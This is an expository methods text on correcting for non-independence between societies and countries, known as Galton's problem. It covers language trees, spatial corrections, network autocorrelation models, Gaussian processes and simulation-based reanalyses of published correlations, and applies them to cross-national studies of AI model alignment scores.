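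Nunn and colleagues simulated 36 societies that spread across a grid, with traits that drifted at random and were sometimes copied from a neighbour. Contrasts had the correct false positive rate, about 5%, without copying, and the rate rose as copying became more common. But in most of these simulations, a society copied both traits at once. *Is horizontal transmission really a problem for phylogenetic comparative methods?* (2010) built on this work and found that tree methods correctly showed no correlation when the traits spread separately.

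Suppose that, among the four societies, B copies both of C's values and becomes (8, 9). The contrast between A and B now looks like a second occasion on which the traits changed together, and the corrected correlation rises from 0.69 to 0.96 (p = 0.04). If B copies only x and becomes (8, 1), the corrected correlation falls to −0.07. So the correction is most likely to fail when values and institutions arrive together, as they did in many colonies.

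Mace replies that borrowing can provide some of the strongest evidence that two traits are connected, as when a society adopts the plough from a distant branch of the tree and then develops another trait that plough-users tend to have. This is right if the second trait develops in response to the first, but if the same settlers brought both, the two changes count as one event. Mace accepts that the method could be suspect if many traits spread like infections, without benefiting the people who adopt them, but sees no evidence that most cultural change is like that.

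Borrowing could also distort the tree itself, since linguists build trees from words and languages borrow words. Greenhill, Currie and Gray (2009), in *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?*, simulated this and found that the branching order survived realistic amounts of borrowing, although the estimated dates of splits tended to be too recent. According to Evans, Greenhill and colleagues (2021), in *The uses and abuses of tree thinking in cultural evolution*, the trees stayed close to the true ones even when languages borrowed about 15% of the traits every thousand years. Heavier borrowing can make neighbours look like relatives. A family tree of football codes, for example, places Canadian football closest to American football, although Canadian football descends from rugby union. The simulations support the use of language trees, but even a correct language tree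 may not show how values were inherited.

### Language as a stand-in for values

Evans and colleagues give examples where language and culture do not match. Reconstructing the history of Christianity on an Indo-European language tree would make no sense, because the religion is much younger than the language family and spread by other routes. Even within language, grammar fits the tree of Austronesian languages less well than vocabulary does, and values could fit worse still.

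Claessens and colleagues estimated that language accounted for much of the variation on both axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Some of that may come from religion or empire rather than descent, because people who share a language often share those too. But correcting standard errors doesn't require knowing why countries resemble each other. Evans and colleagues distinguish methods that reconstruct ancestral societies, which require traits to have evolved along the language tree, from regressions that only control for resemblance. In a regression, estimating λ can reduce the correction if the tree predicts the resemblance poorly.

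λ can weaken the ties in a language tree but can't add missing ones. Because Finnish is unrelated to Swedish, the tree treats Finland and Sweden as almost independent, although they were one kingdom for centuries and lie close together in AI value studies. In *The Potential to Infer the Historical Pattern of Cultural Macroevolution*, Towner reports that for certain traits, models with both language and geography outperformed models with only one.

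Evans and colleagues also warn that phylogenetic least squares attributes to descent any resemblance that descent could explain. If a value spreads quickly among neighbours who are also relatives, the model will attribute its clustering to descent. This matters little to someone who only wants a valid standard error, as long as the model accounts for the resemblance, but it matters a great deal to anyone who interprets λ as a measure of how much people inherit from their ancestors.

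### Does the correction hide real effects?

Some anthropologists complain that tree methods make significant results harder to find and so reduce statistical power. Mace answers that power is the chance of detecting a relationship that exists, and that many of the extra findings from uncorrected tests are false positives. For example, Mace and Fiona Jordan found an apparent link between the sex ratio at birth and brideprice, a payment from the groom's side to the bride's family. The link disappeared once they corrected for shared descent, because low sex ratios and brideprice both cluster in Africa. But brideprice was still more common where adult women were scarce, as expected if men have to compete for wives.

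The reply is right about false positives, but a correction can reduce statistical power. If the residuals don't follow the tree and a researcher fixes λ at 1, the regression gives too much weight to small differences between close relatives, which is a reason to estimate λ when the sample is large enough.

### When the tree is uncertain

Correcting with the wrong tree can make a result look stronger than not correcting at all. If a researcher wrongly pairs A with C and B with D in the four-society example, each pair shows a large change in both variables, and the correlation is 0.995 (p = 0.005). The correlation also depends on the tree's dates. With the right pairs, it is 0.88 if sister societies share half of their history and 0.44 if they share nine-tenths.

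Macklin-Cordes and Round point out that an ordinary regression still implicitly uses a tree, in which every language splits from the root at the same moment, and linguists know that this tree is wrong. They cite several simulation studies in which incomplete or partly mistaken trees still usually did better than no tree.

Researchers can also repeat an analysis on many plausible trees. Mark Pagel and Andrew Meade used more than 500 trees of the Indo-European languages to test whether dowry goes with monogamy, and found that it does. In *Phylogenetic typology*, Jäger and Wahle (2021) studied word order by averaging over 1,000 sampled trees for each language family. Macklin-Cordes and Round measured how closely a sound distinction in 216 Australian languages followed descent, and got nearly the same answer from all 100 trees. Averaging accounts for uncertainty about how the languages branched,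 but it does not help if all the trees share a mistake or if values spread by a different route from words.

When a study covers countries on several continents, the hardest part of building a language tree is connecting the language families. Historical linguists can't establish how most families are related, so a tree that joins them at a single root treats them as independent. Jäger's 2026 analyses used a new tree of 3,399 languages that connects the families by comparing the sounds of words for 105 basic concepts. Of the 84 known families with at least four languages in the tree, 59 each form a single branch, as they should. But after Jäger reduced the tree to the 422 languages in the study of prefixes, Afro-Asiatic, which includes Arabic and Hausa, was in seven pieces. Greek appeared as the closest relative of Germanic, which is probably wrong.

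Jäger uses the tree as a guide to expected similarity rather than as a history, and adds family intercepts because the tree's upper levels are unreliable. An AI evaluator could do the same and repeat the analysis with a conventional classification. The evidence for a link between alignment and income is weak if the link depends on how Arabic is related to Hausa.

Felsenstein described a test, suggested by an unidentified student, that needs only part of the tree. Researchers pick pairs of close relatives whose common ancestors are not shared with any other pair, and count how often the two traits differ in the same direction. In the twenty-country sample described earlier, such pairs would include Egypt and Jordan, and Germany and the Netherlands. If all ten pairs qualified, the result would be significant only if the richer country had the higher alignment score in at least nine. The test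 doesn't require branch lengths, but it doesn't use the size of the differences or any comparisons between pairs, so it will miss weak relationships.

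## Correcting for diffusion and proximity

Finland and Sweden are almost unrelated on a language tree, so a correction for shared descent misses nearly everything they have adopted from each other as neighbours. Corrections for proximity are meant to account for this influence. The simplest ones add one or two variables to the dataset, while the most elaborate ones estimate from the data how quickly similarity declines with distance.

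### Latitude and region

Adding latitude to a regression controls only for how far north or south a country lies. Madrid, Ankara, Beijing and Washington are within two degrees of latitude of one another, so this control puts Spain, Turkey, China and the United States in the same place. It also assumes that the outcome changes in a straight line from south to north, unless the researcher adds squared terms. Latitude is therefore a poor control for diffusion, though, as Claessens and colleagues point out, it may still be a suitable one for climate.

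Region controls give each continent or region its own intercept, so the regression compares countries only with others in the same region. This removes what all countries in a region share, but neighbours within the region may still resemble each other. For example, subtracting the European average could still leave all the Nordic countries above zero and all the Balkan countries below it. The boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. If Turkey counts as Asian, Greece is grouped with Iceland but not with Turkey, although Athens is about 800 kilometres from Ankara and more than 4,000 from Reykjavik.

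Region controls also discard information. If three-quarters of the variation in income lies between regions and the residuals vary as much as before, comparing countries only within regions doubles the standard error of the slope. A correlation can then lose significance just because too little variation in income is left.

Some economists instead control for the predictor's average among all countries within 2,000 kilometres. The regression tests whether countries that are richer than their neighbours have higher alignment scores. This avoids fixed boundaries but also relies on local differences.

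None of these controls guarantees independent residuals, so a researcher who uses them should calculate Moran's I for the residuals afterwards.

### Conley standard errors

Conley standard errors, named after the economist Timothy Conley, leave the estimated slope unchanged and correct only its standard error. They need the distances between countries and a rule for how much weight to give each pair, usually falling to zero at some cutoff. For a regression with one predictor, the variance of the slope is

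Var(b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ K(dᵢⱼ) × (x̃ᵢeᵢ) × (x̃ⱼeⱼ) / (Σᵢ x̃ᵢ²)²

Here x̃ᵢ is how far country i is from the average on the predictor, eᵢ is its residual, and K(dᵢⱼ) is the weight for a pair at distance dᵢⱼ, which is 1 for a country paired with itself. If two neighbours are both rich and both have positive residuals, the product of these values is positive and the standard error grows. In the earlier example of 60 countries in ten groups, a cutoff that matched the groups should make the standard error about 1.5 times as large, which is the correct size.

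Conley standard errors work badly when there are few groups. In the four-society example used to explain independent contrasts, the ordinary slope was 0.96. If A and B count as neighbours with a weight of 1, as do C and D, the values of x̃e are −3.36 and 3.36 in the first pair, and 3.36 and −3.36 in the second. They cancel out within each pair, so the Conley standard error is exactly zero and the slope appears perfectly precise. The tree-based interval for the same data ran from −1.5 to 2.9. As with the two blocs in the Moran's I example, the regression line absorbs nearly everything that the members of each pair share. The problem is less severe in larger samples, but the standard errors still tend to be too small when a few blocs dominate.

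A short cutoff misses some of the dependence, but a very long one does not solve this, because if every pair of countries in the world had a weight of 1, the estimated variance would always be zero. Researchers should therefore report results for several cutoffs.

Even a perfect standard error would leave the slope confounded, as in the British settlement example. A Conley correction also misses dependence between related countries that are far apart, unless the researcher replaces geographic distance with linguistic or genetic distance.

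### The network autocorrelation model

In the 1980s Malcolm Dow and other anthropologists began to build the ties between societies into the regression itself, as in *Galton's Problem as network autocorrelation* (1984). Their early models put the resemblance between neighbours into the errors. Dow (2007), in *Galton's Problem as Multiple Network Autocorrelation Effects*, proposed bringing in the neighbours' scores directly. With a single network of ties, that model is:

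y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y lists the countries' scores and X their predictors, as before. W is a proximity matrix with zeros on the diagonal and each row rescaled to sum to 1, so Wy lists the weighted average score of each country's neighbours. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly a country's score follows that average, and ε is the error term.

Neighbouring countries influence each other in this model. Suppose countries A and B are each other's only neighbour, with ρ at 0.5 and β at 1. Raising A's predictor by one unit raises A's score by 1, which raises B's by 0.5, which raises A's by another 0.25, and so on. In total, A's score rises by 1.33 and B's by 0.67, so β is only the initial effect on A's score. If both predictors rise by one unit, both scores rise by 2.

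The feedback also rules out ordinary regression. A random shock that raises the first country's score also raises its neighbour's, so Wy is correlated with ε and least squares overestimates the neighbour's influence. In a large sample of such pairs, with no predictors and a true ρ of 0.5, it would estimate ρ at 0.8.

Two-stage least squares avoids this by first predicting the average score of Norway's neighbours, typically from the neighbours' own incomes and other predictors. It then uses that prediction in place of the actual average, Wy. The prediction excludes the chance variation in Norway's own score, so that variation cannot feed back through the neighbours. But the method assumes that the neighbours' incomes affect Norway's score only through the neighbours' scores. That would be false if, for example, rich German publishers produced much of the text about Austria from which models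 learn. The method also works worst when income has little effect on scores, because the neighbours' incomes then barely predict them.

Maximum likelihood instead estimates ρ and β together and adds the term ln|I − ρW| to account for the feedback. For a pair of neighbours, this term is ln(1 − ρ²), which falls as ρ rises and pulls the estimate back from 0.8 towards 0.5. The method doesn't need the assumption about neighbours' incomes, but it does assume a distribution for the errors, usually normal with equal variance.

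In the earlier version, the disturbances model, only the part of the score that X doesn't explain spreads between countries: y = Xβ + u, with u = ρWu + ε. Dow argues that the version with Wy will suit comparative studies more often. This makes sense for customs, which one society can copy from another, but is less clear for alignment scores. Swedes may influence Norwegians' values, but an AI model's poor fit to Sweden does not cause a poor fit to Norway. The disturbances model is therefore usually easier to defend when the outcome is an alignment score.

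### Separate matrices for distance and language

W does not have to describe a map. A researcher can build one matrix from distances and another from a language tree, and give each its own coefficient:

y = ρ₁W₁y + ρ₂W₂y + Xβ + ε

In *A Biparametric Approach to Network Autocorrelation*, Dow (1984) modeled the errors with two networks. The 2007 version, which uses the network-lagged dependent variable (Wy), also allows several networks. *Weight Matrices for Cultural Proximity* provides ready-made language matrices for the 186 societies of the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample and for 216 nations.

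The Dow–Eff functions, a set of programs for the statistical language R, instead combine the matrices into one. *Using the Dow-Eff functions in R* includes an example that predicts in which of 1,235 societies a husband moves to his wife's group after the first years of marriage. The best mix the program found was 25% distance and 75% language. The neighbours' average was by far the strongest predictor and accounted for about 60% of the variation that the model explained.

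The example also shows why the diagnostic tests matter. The neighbours' predictors forecast Wy well (F = 49, where values below 10 indicate a weak forecast), but a second test rejected the assumption that these predictors are unrelated to the residuals, and a third rejected the form of the model. The coefficient on Wy was 3.06. The averages in the output imply that the rows of W add up to 1, so each round of influence would be about three times as large as the last, which makes no sense as a rate of diffusion. Wy may still absorb some of the clustering, but its coefficient is not a credible measure of how much societies copy one another.

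### Gaussian processes

In the network model, the researcher decides beforehand how quickly W declines with distance. A Gaussian process estimates this from the data. It gives each country an adjustment up or down and assumes that nearby countries have similar adjustments. A common form is

Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ) = σ² × exp(−dᵢⱼ/ℓ)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between two countries, σ² is the variance of the adjustments and ℓ determines how fast the resemblance fades. The regression then works much like phylogenetic least squares, with a covariance matrix that comes from a map instead of a tree.

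The rate at which resemblance declines with distance can differ greatly between variables. For countries 1,000 kilometres apart, Claessens and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 for GDP growth and 0.96 for traditional versus secular values. The implied correlations at longer distances depend on the formula. The squared exponential, another common choice, uses the square of the distance, so resemblance declines more slowly at first and then faster.

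| Formula | 1,000 km | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | 5,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Squared exponential | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Exponential | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Squared exponential | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

Researchers can fit both and compare them with a criterion such as Akaike's, which rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters. The data may not be enough to choose between them. The 95% interval for the 0.42 ran from 0.07 to 0.90, or from near independence to near duplication. A Bayesian model carries this uncertainty into the interval for the slope. With ten or thirteen countries, the estimated rate would depend mainly on the researcher's assumptions.

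Calculating distances from raw latitude and longitude can produce large errors. Fiji and Samoa are about 1,150 kilometres apart but lie on opposite sides of the 180th meridian, so a program that treats longitude as an ordinary number places them 350 degrees apart. Measuring distances over the earth's surface avoids this error, and the exponential formula remains valid with them.

A Gaussian process also doesn't account for borders. Helsinki and Tallinn are about 80 kilometres apart, so the model's prior gives Finland and Estonia almost the same adjustment, although Finland was a market democracy while Estonia was part of the Soviet Union until 1991. If income changes gradually across the map, the adjustments can also absorb part of its real effect.

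### Tone and humidity, step by step

Bromham and Yaxley's reanalysis of tonal languages, mentioned earlier, applies such a correction. In the 2015 paper that introduced the hypothesis, Caleb Everett, Damián Blasi and Seán Roberts proposed that dry air makes tones harder to produce by drying out the vocal folds, so over thousands of years languages in dry places should be less likely to develop or keep them.

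Of the 527 languages in the reanalysis, 220 have tones. Bromham and Yaxley first ran a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and treated the languages as independent. The odds that a language has tones rose by 35% for each additional unit of their humidity measure (95% interval 13% to 62%, p = 0.001).

They then calculated Moran's I for the residuals and got 0.152, compared with an expected −0.002. The standard deviation under independence was only 0.007, so the result was about 22 standard deviations above the expected value. The p-value of 0.001 was therefore unreliable.

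Finally, they refitted the regression with a covariance that decays exponentially with the distance between languages. Once the model accounted for where a language is spoken and whether the languages around it have tones, humidity no longer helped predict whether that language has tones.

Other correlations in the same data suggest that the original p-value meant little. Humidity predicted whether a language has a passive voice at least as well as it predicted tone (p < 0.001). Languages in dry places were more likely to have a past tense (p = 0.017), and tonal languages tended to be spoken in places with a greater variety of amphibians (p = 0.003).

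Bromham and Yaxley caution that this removes one piece of support for the hypothesis but does not disprove it. They are right, because humidity changes gradually over long distances, and a spatial model attributes much of such a pattern to location. Even a real effect could therefore disappear if it worked mainly at the scale of continents.

Hartmann, Roberts and colleagues (2024), who included one of the hypothesis's original proponents, tested it more directly in *Investigating environmental effects on phonology using diachronic models*. They used a dated family tree of the Bantu languages of Africa, which also estimates where the ancestral languages were spoken, and climate simulations covering the past 10,000 years. Bantu had looked promising because *Robust, Causal, and Incremental Approaches to Investigating Linguistic Adaptation* had found that when Jita and Gwere split, one moving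 to a humid region and the other to a dry one, their tones changed as predicted.

Across 210 Bantu languages, humidity and the number of tones were still weakly correlated (r = 0.07) after correcting only for the family tree, and the evidence favoured a correlation over none by almost nine to one. But this correction doesn't account for borrowing between languages. Hartmann and colleagues therefore modelled how the number of tones changed along each branch of the tree, with separate terms for humidity, close relatives and nearby languages. They found no evidence that humidity affects tone. They studied only one language family and call for tests on others.

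A correlation that remains after correcting for distance can still be misleading. Bromham and colleagues had earlier examined the theory that people in hot countries use more spices because spices kill microbes. The link with temperature disappeared once they accounted for neighbouring and related cuisines, but a link with food-borne illness remained. But spice use was also strongly correlated with fatal traffic accidents, and GDP per capita predicted spice use better than food-borne illness did. AI value studies face the same difficulty because income, internet use and governance are correlated with one another, and adjusting for location cannot show which of them matters.

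### Neighbours who are also relatives

Researchers often interpret the effect of a distance matrix as diffusion and the effect of a language matrix as descent. *Diffusion and Inheritance of Language and Culture* describes several analyses of the same data from New Guinea that did this. All found that communities closer together were more alike even with language held constant. Most also found an effect of language with distance held constant, but this result depended on how they defined cultural similarity.

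Distance and language matrices only approximately separate diffusion from shared descent. A distance matrix also picks up shared climate and, because related peoples often stay near each other, descent that the language tree misses. A language matrix picks up some diffusion, since ideas may pass more easily from Spanish speakers to Portuguese speakers than to Finnish speakers.

Overlap between the matrices also makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If the neighbours' average and the relatives' average have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The estimates then depend heavily on the few pairs of countries that are close by one measure but not the other, such as Austria and Hungary, which are neighbours with unrelated languages, or Britain and Australia, which share a language but are far apart.

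*Deep cultural ancestry and human development indicators across nation states* handles both at once by building them into a single covariance matrix:

V = (1 − φ)[(1 − λ)h + λΣ] + φW

Σ contains shared ancestry from the language tree, W contains geographic proximity, and h is each country's independent variation. The parameter φ is the share of variation that follows geography, and λ divides the rest between ancestry and independent variation. With φ at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, two countries with a shared ancestry of 0.75 and a proximity of 0.5 have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.425.

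In that study of 44 Eurasian countries, geography seemed to matter more than ancestry for human development. Claessens and colleagues found strong signals of both in more than 160 nations worldwide. Settler states may partly explain the difference, because they add many pairs of related countries that are far apart. An evaluator who only wants a valid standard error can include both matrices without determining how much each contributes.

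### Ties that neither the map nor the tree shows

Some of the strongest connections between countries come from colonial history, religion or migration rather than geography or language. Senegal and Vietnam had the same colonial ruler, the Philippines and Poland are both largely Catholic, and migrants connect Turkey with Germany. In *Shared cultural ancestry predicts the global diffusion of democracy*, Kyritsis, Matthews and colleagues (2022) studied 221 modern and historical nations and found that religion can matter separately from language. Countries with related languages, and more recently those with related religions, have had more similar levels of democracy. Neither proximity nor a language or religion that the countries share today explained this similarity.

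A researcher can turn each of these ties into a matrix, for example from the share of a country's residents who were born in another country. The network model has an advantage here because W can give the two directions of a tie different weights. American films and television, for instance, probably influence Jamaica far more than Jamaican ones influence the United States. A Gaussian process or a tree-based regression can't represent this difference because it uses a covariance matrix, which by definition has the same value in both directions.

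In AI studies, shared training text can also link countries, even without contact between their people. For example, models learn about Mexico and Peru partly from the same Spanish text, so a model's errors about the two countries may be similar even where Mexicans and Peruvians disagree.

*The Use of Cross-Cultural Research Methodology in the Study of Deep History* points out that the network model requires researchers to specify the relevant historical relationships themselves. Someone could therefore try ten relationship matrices and report only the one that keeps income significant, which would defeat the purpose of the correction. The choice of matrix should be based on an argument, made before anyone has seen the results, about how the countries came to be alike.

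### Diffusion as evidence

Korotayev and de Munck have suggested calling Galton's problem "Galton's Asset", because the pattern of resemblance also shows how traits spread. For example, *The State and the Supernatural* used Dow and Eff's methods to reanalyze an earlier finding that belief in gods who enforce human morality is more common in large societies, which tend to live in rich environments and to wage war. The reanalysis found such gods to be less common in rich environments and among societies that often fought external wars. The most significant influence on the belief was transmission across geographic space, which a conventional regression leaves out.

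A snapshot can't establish transmission, since neighbours may believe in similar gods because they live in similar conditions. Data over time are more convincing. In *Shared Cultural History as a Predictor of Political and Economic Changes*, Matthews, Passmore and colleagues (2016) proposed that ties between languages track norms that influence how political and economic changes spread between countries. Kyritsis and colleagues later found that, for most of the past 50 years, the level of democracy among a nation's linguistic relatives predicted its own democratic path years or even decades later. A chance event in the later period can't have caused the relatives' earlier scores, which removes the feedback that biases ρ in a snapshot. However, a shared cause that affected some relatives sooner than others could still produce the pattern.

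Comparing a model's errors across countries can help explain its alignment scores. If, after accounting for income, the errors were similar in Mexico, Argentina and Spain but differed between Spain and France, that would suggest they came from the text the model learned from. Researchers could test this by changing the amount of Spanish in the training data. If the errors were instead similar in neighbouring countries that speak different languages, and became less similar with distance, values shared by neighbouring populations would be a more likely explanation.

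## Which corrections work, by simulation and reanalysis

Most researchers who compare countries use none of these corrections. Claessens and colleagues selected 100 cross-national articles published up to 2018, taking the 50 with the most citations per year on economic development and the 50 with the most on values. They checked all 4,308 cross-national analyses in the articles' main text for any attempt to deal with non-independence, counting even a control for latitude or for having been a colony.

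Of the articles on economic development, 42% tried to correct for non-independence at least once, compared with 8% (four of 50) of the articles on values. The rates for individual analyses were much lower, at about 5% for economic development and 1% for values, because an article that corrects one analysis usually leaves many others uncorrected. Corrections did not become more common over time. Among the articles on values, those in higher-impact journals were less likely to include one. AI value studies take their surveys from this literature, and so far most of them also don't correct for non-independence.

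### 236 nations and no true effect

Claessens and colleagues tested corrections on simulated data, where the right answer is known. They simulated a predictor and an outcome for 236 nations, with no causal link between the two. In each variable, 20%, 50% or 80% of the variation followed either geographic distance or a language tree, and the rest was random for each nation. They generated 100 datasets for each combination, ran eleven kinds of regression on every dataset, and counted how often the 95% interval for the slope excluded zero. A sound method should do this about 5% of the time.

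The table shows the results when the shared part made up 80% of the variation in each variable. That is high but realistic, since language accounts for about 80% of the variation in survival versus self-expression values.

| Correction | False positives, dependence by distance | False positives, dependence by descent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% |
| Latitude or longitude | Above 50% | Little change |
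| Language-family effects | Above 50% | 32% |
| Conley standard errors | At least 40% | Little change |
| Continent effects | 35% | Little change |
| Gaussian process over location | 23% | Still too high |
| Predictor's average within 2,000 km | 6% | Little change |
| Linguistic covariance | Still too high | Expected level |
| Gaussian process and linguistic covariance | About the same as the Gaussian process alone | Expected level |

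A false positive rate of 77% means that the true standard error was nearly seven times the reported one. The effective number of countries was about six, meaning that the 236 nations carried about as much information on this correlation as six independent ones. When the dependence came from shared descent, the effective number was about 52. The difference may arise because geographic distance relates every pair of countries to some degree, whereas languages from different families count as unrelated.

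AI studies cover fewer countries, so each country has fewer neighbouring or related countries in the sample, and false positive rates are less inflated. For 59 countries drawn at random from the 236, the same formula gives false positive rates of roughly 57% and 15%. Real samples often include most of Europe and little of Africa, which would raise the rates.

Conley standard errors failed even though Claessens and colleagues tried a range of distance cutoffs for each dataset and kept the one that produced the largest standard error, making false positives less likely. Timothy Conley, who invented the method, has since found a similar problem. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), he and Kelly generated pairs of unrelated spatial patterns across 250 imaginary towns and regressed one on the other. Conley's correction gave far fewer false positives than no correction,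 but still too many when the clustering was strong.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each percentage comes from only 100 datasets. The 23% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and the 6% is compatible with a true rate from 2% to 13%. Language-family effects, at 32%, may be no better than no correction.

### Why the best method had an advantage

Linguistic covariance performed perfectly in the data with dependence by descent, but the model received the same matrix that had generated the data. Nobody analysing real countries knows the true matrix, so linguistic covariance is likely to perform worse in practice. The Gaussian process had the harder task of estimating from the data how resemblance declines with distance, and it left a rate of 23%.

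*Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process*, a defence of the simulations, reasonably argues that the failure of the usual controls is worrying whether or not anything better exists. The simulations model a plausible way that countries came to be alike, and a control that fails on the simulated data is unlikely to work on real data, where religion, empire and migration connect countries too. The evidence against latitude and continent controls is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

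An evaluator should include both a language matrix and a map. The language matrix alone left false positives in data that clustered by distance, and the map alone left them in data that clustered by descent. Including both did about as well as the better of the two in each case, as the last row of the table shows.

### Can the corrections still find a real effect?

A method that never detects anything has no false positives, so Claessens and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect real correlations, repeating the simulation with true values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The usual standard for adequate statistical power is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Under strong dependence by distance, both continent effects and the 2,000-kilometre control fell short of 80% for a correlation of 0.3, so the 2,000-kilometre control's low false positive rate came with reduced power. The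 Gaussian process reached 80% for correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 at every level of dependence by distance. Even for a correlation of 0.5, only the models with linguistic covariance reached 80% under dependence by descent.

These power figures depend on where the simulation puts the true correlation, which is only between the parts of the two variables that are specific to each country. When 80% of the variation in both variables is shared between countries, the country-specific parts make up the remaining fifth, so a true correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.1 to the overall correlation. That 0.1 is hard to detect with an ordinary regression because the accidental correlations are much larger. A model that separates out the shared variation can detect it more easily.

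Real effects need not work as they do in the simulation. If wealth improves a model's fit to a country, it should do so whether that wealth is unique to the country or shared across its region. An ordinary regression would then have more of the effect to detect, and a method that compares only neighbours would discard much of it. The simulation supports using the two matrices when the cause varies between neighbours, but it is less informative about causes that vary mainly between regions.

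### Twelve published correlations

Claessens and colleagues next applied the two matrices to published results. Data were available for 47 of the 100 articles. They looked for important, statistically significant correlations, one per article, and stopped when they had reproduced twelve, six on economic development and six on values. They publicly registered these twelve before running any corrected model.

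The economic studies included tests of whether natural disasters promote growth, whether inequality hinders economic development and whether places with a long history of statehood develop faster. The studies of values covered infectious disease and individualism, the strictness of social norms, traditional values, attitudes to homosexuality, women's employment where farmers historically used the plough, and social trust. Sample sizes ranged from 28 to 103 nations.

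Most of the correlations shrank, some by as much as half. After correction, six of the twelve had intervals that included zero. These came from four of the six economic studies, when the model controlled for distance, and two of the six studies of values, when it controlled for language. The intervals for the other four correlations involving values still excluded zero.

The estimate of one half is rough because it comes from only twelve correlations (95% interval about 21% to 79%). The apparent difference between economics and values could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.57). The sample includes only correlations that were already significant and reproducible, so it can't reveal real relationships that an uncorrected analysis missed.

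The twelve outcomes differed greatly in how strongly they clustered. Language accounted for an estimated 89% of the variation in women's employment but only 7% of that in confidence in institutions. As one would expect, correlations tended to shrink more after correction when dependence was stronger, but there were too few studies to rule out no relationship or the opposite one. An evaluator therefore can't yet predict from Moran's I how much a particular correlation will shrink, and has to run the corrected model.

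### Persistence studies in economics

A large economics literature on "persistence" relates present-day outcomes to conditions in the same places centuries ago. The t-statistics in these studies (the estimate divided by its standard error) are often 4 or higher, which seems too large for chance or selective reporting to explain. In 2020 the economist Morgan Kelly replicated 25 of these analyses. Claessens and colleagues report that more than half of the relationships weakened after Kelly corrected for spatial dependence.

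Conley and Kelly extended this work to 30 studies from leading journals. They also simulated two unrelated but strongly clustered variables across 250 towns. When the standard errors ignored the clustering, the t-statistic exceeded 4 in 8% of cases. It had to reach 4.4, rather than about 2, to be significant at the 5% level.

They also developed a placebo test that AI evaluators could use. A researcher replaces the real predictor with random numbers that cluster on the map in the same way, runs the regression, and repeats this many times. If the standard errors are right, about 5% of the fake predictors will be significant. In the 24 persistence studies where Conley and Kelly could run this test, the median share of significant fake predictors was 27%. Shuffling the real values among places would not work, for the same reason it fails in a Mantel test of two clustered variables.

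Simple controls for region and latitude, or for longitude and latitude in studies of smaller areas, made about a third of the 30 results non-significant. In a study of whether technology in 1000 BC predicts modern wealth, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.83. For the link between the plough and gender roles, which was also among Claessens and colleagues' twelve, the p-value rose from below 0.001 to 0.045, and it was 0.085 in the placebo test. The result of a study of individualism on the American frontier remained significant, with a placebo p-value of about 0.001.

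Conley and Kelly then used a stricter method, with flexible controls for location and standard errors that allowed for dependence within a few large areas, usually four. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. Some of the other 28 may still be real, because with four areas a t-statistic has to exceed about 3.2 to be significant at the 5% level, so the method will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly conclude that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

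They also estimated each effect separately within large areas. In two-thirds of the studies, the effect in at least one area was in the opposite direction to the overall effect. In one study, this was true of every area, so the overall result came entirely from differences between areas. The region-by-region check suggested earlier for alignment and income would catch such a case.

### Parasites and eight cultural traits

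*Parasites and politics* tests a theory that infectious disease shapes culture, for example by making people more conformist or wary of outsiders. The reanalysis covered 50 nations, eight traits and two measures of parasite load. Without correction, seven of the eight traits correlated with both measures. Bromham and colleagues corrected for language and distance together, then tested rival explanations.

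| Result | Traits |
|---|---|
| No clear link even before correction | Importance of a partner's looks |
| Weak or absent after correcting for language and distance | Attitudes to casual sex, authoritarianism |
| Survived that correction, but not adjustment for other cultural traits | Democracy, language diversity |
| Survived both, but parasites predicted the trait no better than climate, population size or biodiversity did | Traditionalism, religiosity, collectivism |

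Five of the seven correlations therefore survived the correction for Galton's problem but failed for other reasons. This is a concern for studies of alignment and income, because a link that holds after correction with both matrices may still be due to internet use or governance.

### What a failed reanalysis means

Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reject the original studies' claims, because they mostly reanalysed the first and simplest regression in each article, with one predictor and no controls. A study's own controls, such as religion or income, may have removed the clustering from the residuals, in which case its full model was sound.

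That defence does not work for the persistence studies. Conley and Kelly started from one of the leading regressions in each article, with its full set of controls, and most of the results still lost significance. But persistence studies are especially likely to fail because their predictors often vary very smoothly across the map. Their failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many correlations with AI alignment would fail.

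An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no effect. In one example from Claessens's tutorial, which uses simulated data for 36 OECD nations, the slope was 0.38 (interval 0.09 to 0.68) before correction and 0.30 (−0.04 to 0.63) after a correction for linguistic proximity. Claessens concludes that the relationship "goes away", but the estimate fell by only about a fifth, and under the corrected model the probability that the slope is positive is still about 96%. In the tutorial's spatial example, the slope fell much further, from 0.55 to 0.32, although the corrected interval (−0.13 to 0.74) still included the original estimate. An evaluator should report how far the estimate moved as well as whether the interval includes zero.

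### When the correction removes a real effect

A more fundamental objection is that the cause may have spread with people and institutions. Suppose British settlers brought a legal system that made their colonies rich. Australia, Canada and New Zealand would share that legal system, and it would be a real cause of their similar wealth. A correction for shared descent would treat the three as close to a single case, and the effect might no longer be significant. If the model gave English-speaking settler countries their own intercept, it could not estimate the effect from them, because they would all have the same legal system.

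The correction still gives an accurate estimate of the strength of the evidence. The settlers also brought the English language, Protestant churches and trade with Britain, and data from three countries that received all of these influences can't show which ones mattered. Countries that received only some of them are more informative. Kenya and India, for example, got English and British law but few settlers.

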